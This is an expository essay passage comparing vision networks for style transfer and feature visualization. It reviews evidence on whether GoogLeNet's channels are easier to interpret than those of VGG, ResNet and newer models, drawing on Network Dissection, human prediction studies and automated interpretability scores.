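Style transfer is a useful comparison because it relies on the same kind of calculation as DeepDream and appeared in the same summer. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced it that August in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, using VGG-19. They wrote that the network rivaled people on a recognition benchmark and was publicly available in Caffe. Both reasons applied about equally well to GoogLeNet. VGG-19 was large and came from Oxford, while the researchers were in Tübingen, so a new technique did not need a small network or one built in-house.

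VGG had a technical advantage in early tests of style transfer. In *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Nikulin and Novak (2016) compared four networks and found that GoogLeNet performed about as well as AlexNet, while both VGG networks did much better. They attributed the difference to the first layer. GoogLeNet moves its 7-by-7 filters two pixels at a time and AlexNet moves its 11-by-11 filters four at a time, so both lose fine detail. VGG moves its 3-by-3 filters one pixel at a time. Style transfer needs fine detail to reproduce brushstrokes, but DeepDream can succeed without reproducing any particular texture, so the best network may differ between the two techniques.

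By 2018, researchers had proposed other causes. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists two existing hypotheses: that VGG's large size lets it keep information other networks discard, and that other networks shrink their feature maps too aggressively. It adds a third, that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks make the picture harder to optimize. Switching from pixels to a Fourier basis gave attractive results with a network that had previously produced poor ones, so the method caused at least part of the problem.

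In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos removed the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, and its style transfer became much better. Further changes that made the network more like VGG improved the results slightly. When they put the residual connections back, the pictures became the worst in the comparison.

Their explanation is that large activations tend to persist. The sum in a ResNet block includes the previous activation, which is never negative because it has passed through a ReLU. An activation of 5 stays at 5 or grows unless the block contributes a negative number. In deeper layers, a few channels came to dominate, and the program copied the patterns those channels detected at the expense of the rest of the style. Wang and his co-authors reduced this dominance by applying a softmax to the activations before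 comparing them. In a test with ImageNet-trained networks, viewers preferred the corrected ResNet to the uncorrected one 83% of the time, and to an ordinary VGG 67% of the time.

This is more direct evidence against residual connections than Fel's, but it may not apply to feature visualization. Style transfer uses all of a layer's channels, so a few dominant ones can distort the whole result. They matter less when a program maximizes only one channel. Training also matters. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, examined networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and Wang and colleagues report that such training significantly improved a ResNet's style transfer.

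GoogLeNet has no residual connections, so they can't explain its poor results in 2016 either. Wang and his co-authors count InceptionV3 among the networks with shortcut connections, but its modules, like GoogLeNet's, have no residual connections. They do note that InceptionV3's structure differs and that their correction helped it less.

A larger comparison found little difference between the best networks. *Is Bigger Always Better?* (An, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran the original style transfer algorithm on 28 networks, with 1,092 combinations of content and style, and collected 2,072 rankings of the results from five of the best. The average ranks were 2.88 for GoogLeNet, 2.91 for MobileNetV2, 2.95 for InceptionV3, 2.99 for VGG-19 and 3.06 for ResNet-34. Random ranking would give each an average of 3. ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 both have residual connections, so they show that these connections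 do not always ruin style transfer.

It is unclear why GoogLeNet did so much better than in 2016. An and his co-authors used a version with batch normalization, which the published design lacks, and they may also have chosen different layers. The choice of layers depends on the network. A script quoted in the forum thread *Style Transfer w/ Inception v1* uses the same settings for VGG-16 and VGG-19 but a separate set for GoogLeNet, with the content taken from much earlier layers.

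DeepDream and style transfer thus left researchers with different default networks, although both networks were trained on ImageNet and neither has residual connections. In each case, the default was the network used when the technique first became famous. VGG's early technical advantage can't fully explain why it remained the default for so long. In 2023, An and colleagues still described VGG-19 as a long-standing convention, even though their GoogLeNet produced equally good pictures with about a thirteenth of the computation.

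## Whether GoogLeNet's channels are easier to understand

In 2018, Google's researchers reported their impression that GoogLeNet's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Lucid's notebook on semantic dictionaries repeats this impression and contrasts GoogLeNet with networks whose meaningful ideas are "more entangled or less aligned with the neuron directions".

If GoogLeNet's channels are easier to understand, that is a better reason to study it than its size or its lack of residual connections. People would have to be able to name what a typical channel responds to, or predict which pictures activate it, and do so better for GoogLeNet than for other networks on the same test. Researchers have tried both kinds of test, and the two give different rankings of the networks.

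### Matching channels to labeled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether the places where a channel is most active match something people have a word for. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, in which most pictures have labels down to the pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. For each channel, the program does the following:

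1. It runs all the pictures through the network and finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the picture and marks the area above that level.
3. It compares the marked area M with the area L that people labeled as a given concept, adding up the pixels over all pictures:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

4. It assigns the channel the concept with the highest ratio, as long as the ratio is above 0.04.

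Suppose a channel's marked area covers 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two overlap in 400. The ratio is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11, so the channel counts as a dog detector. The threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size need to overlap by only 8%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

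Bau and colleagues scored the last convolutional layer of each network by the number of different concepts its channels detect. ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer account adds a newer network, DenseNet, in second place. GoogLeNet is next to last in both rankings, which is evidence against Google's impression.

But the score depends heavily on the layer's width. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives the number of object detectors for the highest- and lowest-ranked networks. The last column of the table divides the number of different objects by the number of channels.

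| Network | Training data | Channels in last layer | Object detectors | Different objects | Different objects per 100 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

ResNet-152 detects more objects in total than AlexNet, but it has eight times as many channels, and many of them detect the same thing. AlexNet detects more objects per channel. When Zhou and colleagues compared networks on all kinds of concepts, not only objects, VGG detected the most per channel.

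GoogLeNet ranked below VGG even though its last module has twice as many channels as VGG's last layer, so width cannot explain the ranking. Training data may be part of the reason. The 2017 bar chart appears to sort the networks by score, with the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet just ahead of the ImageNet-trained VGG. VGG's lead comes from copies trained on Places. The Lucid weights were trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet comparison is more relevant, and it seems to favor GoogLeNet slightly.

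The choice of layer also puts GoogLeNet at a disadvantage. Its last layer is module 5b, where Schubert's catalog lists mostly "nonsensical collages". Bau and colleagues searched whole networks for the two channels that best match each of five concepts: house, dog, train, plant and airplane. Eight of GoogLeNet's ten channels were in 4e, and the two train detectors were in 5b. All ten of ResNet's channels and nine of VGG's were in their networks' last layers. A ranking based on each network's best layer might therefore place GoogLeNet higher.

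The method also doesn't count a channel as interpretable if it detects something missing from Broden. Broden has 584 objects but no category for shapes, so GoogLeNet's curve detectors would probably count as uninterpretable. Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment on AlexNet. Raters could make sense of 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, and they accepted the program's label for 71% of those. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%.

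One of the experiments does support the idea that single channels are meaningful, though not only in GoogLeNet. Bau and colleagues replaced the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, but the number of different concepts that single channels detected fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single channels.

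### Predicting which picture activates a channel

A person can understand a channel without having a word for what it detects. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this kind of understanding with a prediction task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The reference images were real photographs in one condition and feature visualizations in the other.

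The researchers compared GoogLeNet with eight newer networks:

- four other convolutional networks, ResNet-50, a wider version of it, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B
- a vision transformer, ViT-B
- a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on 400 million images with captions, in the manner of CLIP
- a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples

They selected 767 units at random and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

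With real photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. GoogLeNet could have a smaller advantage that they had little chance of confirming.

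With synthetic images, people did worse on every network tested. The researchers left out both vision transformers because they had no visualization method they trusted for those networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later showed the scores in a chart that runs only from 55% to 75%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet. This is some evidence that GoogLeNet is unusual, because a standard ResNet-50 needed adversarial training to do about as well.

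Even a score of 80% shows only a limited understanding, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs on the ordinary and CLIP-style ResNet-50. Scores fell sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of activations, and with synthetic reference images people did little better than guessing. The researchers did not repeat this with GoogLeNet. OpenAI's curve detector 3b:379 usually activates only weakly, so a test limited to extremes would miss most of its behavior too.

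### Why the two rankings can both be right

*Network Dissection* ranks ResNet well above GoogLeNet, but the 2023 experiment found no advantage for ResNet. These results are compatible because *Network Dissection* counts the different concepts in a layer, while the experiment averages how well people understand individual units.

Suppose one layer has 1,000 channels, and 300 of them are clear detectors for 100 different objects. Another has 200 channels, and 120 of them are clear detectors for 60 different objects. The first layer detects more objects, but a randomly chosen channel is twice as likely to be clear in the second (60% against 30%). Someone who cares about how much of the visual world a network covers should prefer the first layer, but a researcher who plans to examine every channel, as OpenAI's researchers did, has more reason to prefer the second.

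The experiments also used different layers and networks. Bau and colleagues based their ranking on only the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues selected units from throughout each network. The 2023 experiment included neither AlexNet nor VGG-16, the main alternatives when Mordvintsev developed DeepDream, so it can't show that GoogLeNet was the best choice in 2015, though it can show that newer networks are no easier to understand.

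### The effect of tuning methods on GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet's good results with synthetic images may come partly from the visualization method. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly chosen the method's settings by looking at GoogLeNet. Those fixed settings worked poorly on other networks, and sometimes even two units in the same layer needed different settings.

They therefore set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. The program took at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients showed that progress had leveled off. It then searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This removed GoogLeNet's most obvious advantage, but the researchers could not revisit every choice in the method. Someone comparing GoogLeNet's polished images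 with a ResNet's poor ones in 2018 would have had even more trouble telling whether the difference came from the network or the method.

In the prediction experiment by Fel's team, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which would activate a unit more (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). Here too, both the visualization method and the network affected how often they were right. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, so the experiment does not show where GoogLeNet would rank.

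Tuning cannot explain GoogLeNet's scores with real photographs, because finding the photographs requires no optimization. But the choice of units may have helped GoogLeNet in both conditions. Following earlier studies, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of Inception modules. For the other convolutional networks, they also included normalization layers and convolutions inside blocks. If units at the end of a block are easier to understand, GoogLeNet's sample was easier than the others.

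It is also unclear how far the scores apply to the Lucid weights. Zimmermann and colleagues list GoogLeNet at 6.8 million parameters, which matches neither the published design (7.0 million) nor torchvision's copy (6.6 million), so the parameter count does not show which trained copy they used.

### Real photographs explain channels better than synthetic images

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the prediction task in an earlier study of GoogLeNet, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They found that synthetic images helped people predict a channel's response, but real photographs helped more. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, this was one of the first experiments to measure whether the synthetic images were useful, years after the method for making them had matured. Their own results extend Borowski's finding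 to other networks.

The task somewhat favors photographs over synthetic images, because participants choose between two photographs. They can pick the one with a bird without knowing which feature of such pictures the channel detects, so synthetic images rarely gain an advantage by isolating that feature. Still, GoogLeNet's synthetic images, the best known of their kind, were less useful for this task than photographs found by a simple search through the dataset.

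Synthetic images can also mislead. *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) altered networks so that their feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns while the networks still responded normally to ordinary pictures. This shows that a visualization can misrepresent a channel, not that any particular image in GoogLeNet's catalog does. In their most careful work, OpenAI's researchers guarded against this problem by also examining dataset examples and weights. For most of the catalog's 5,484 channels, nobody has published checks as thorough as those for the curve detectors.

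Newer methods may narrow the gap between synthetic and real images. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study in which 58 people rated synthetic images against a word or a set of real examples, and described some of the synthetic images in their own words. The new method's images were easier to understand than those of competing methods. The low synthetic scores from 2023 may therefore reflect the older method as much as the networks.

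### An automated score for 835 networks

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that a full test of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. For their 2024 study, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. It compares each of the two test photographs, q₊ and q₋, with the strongly activating references E₊ and the weakly activating ones E₋:

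Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = σ( α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

Here s is the average similarity, p is the estimated chance of a correct choice, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α sets how far a given difference in similarity moves p from 50%. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1. With α set to 5 for illustration, p is σ(2), or 88%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

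The scores agree well with human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across the networks of the 2023 study and 0.80 for single units, close to the limit set by noise in the human data. The researchers used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

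Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks for interpretability, and GoogLeNet ranked first. This is the strongest evidence for Google's impression. The scores used real photographs, so the tuning of feature visualization could not have affected them. Almost all the networks came from the timm library, which also offers VGG networks, so the comparison probably included VGG.

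The advantage is small, however, with average scores ranging from about 0.80 to 0.91 across networks. Within GoogLeNet, the 42 hardest units averaged 0.63 and the 42 easiest 0.99, so the choice of channel matters much more than the choice of network. The best units were about equally clear in most networks, and the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were hard to interpret. GoogLeNet's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from having few incomprehensible channels.

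The average also depends on which types of layers are measured. Convolutional layers scored higher than normalization layers, so a network measured mainly at its convolutions has an advantage. Scores also tended to rise with depth and then drop in the last tenth of the network. If GoogLeNet follows this pattern, *Network Dissection* measured it at an unfavorable depth.

### A shortcut in the prediction task

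An experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem with the task behind all these scores. The researchers suspected that people could answer correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, someone could choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects.

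To test this, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above the one for the transformer, so the transformer now ranks higher.

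The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 starts higher, so it has less room to improve. It gains 23 of a possible 40 points and the transformer gains about 26 of a possible 46, which is roughly 57% for both. ResNet-50's original lead disappears whether one compares the points gained or the share of possible points gained.

Colin and colleagues did not retest GoogLeNet. If its baseline is as high as ResNet-50's, some of its score also comes from elimination. The automated score has the same weakness because its formula also uses the weakly activating references. A six-point shift in the baseline is more than half the range between the best and worst of the 835 networks, so GoogLeNet's first place is less secure than it seems from the large number of units.

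In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues avoided the shortcut by asking people to click where a feature appears in a new picture, or to describe it in words. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. Four widely used recent networks, including CLIP, scored lower than an ordinary vision transformer of the same size trained on labeled images. This agrees with the 2023 finding that newer networks are no easier to understand, but all six networks tested were transformers, so we don't know how GoogLeNet would score.

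### Possible causes

The evidence supports a modest version of Google's impression. GoogLeNet is among the easier networks to understand one channel at a time, and possibly the easiest, but the margin is small. Google's researchers did not know why, but experiments by other groups suggest two possible causes.

One possible explanation is that less accurate classifiers learn simpler features. Across the 835 networks, accuracy and the automated score had a correlation of about −0.5. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50, its score jumped to around 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. GoogLeNet is less accurate than most modern networks, so this could explain part of its lead, though a correlation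 of −0.5 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The other possible explanation is that the published design lacks batch normalization. When Bau and colleagues added it to an AlexNet trained on Places, the number of different concepts in the last convolutional layer fell considerably, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix concepts across channels, much as their random mixtures did. Yet ResNet uses batch normalization and still came first in their ranking, so other factors can outweigh the effect. A more direct test would be to train two copies of GoogLeNet that differ only in batch normalization, since the Lucid and TF-Slim copies differ in other ways too.
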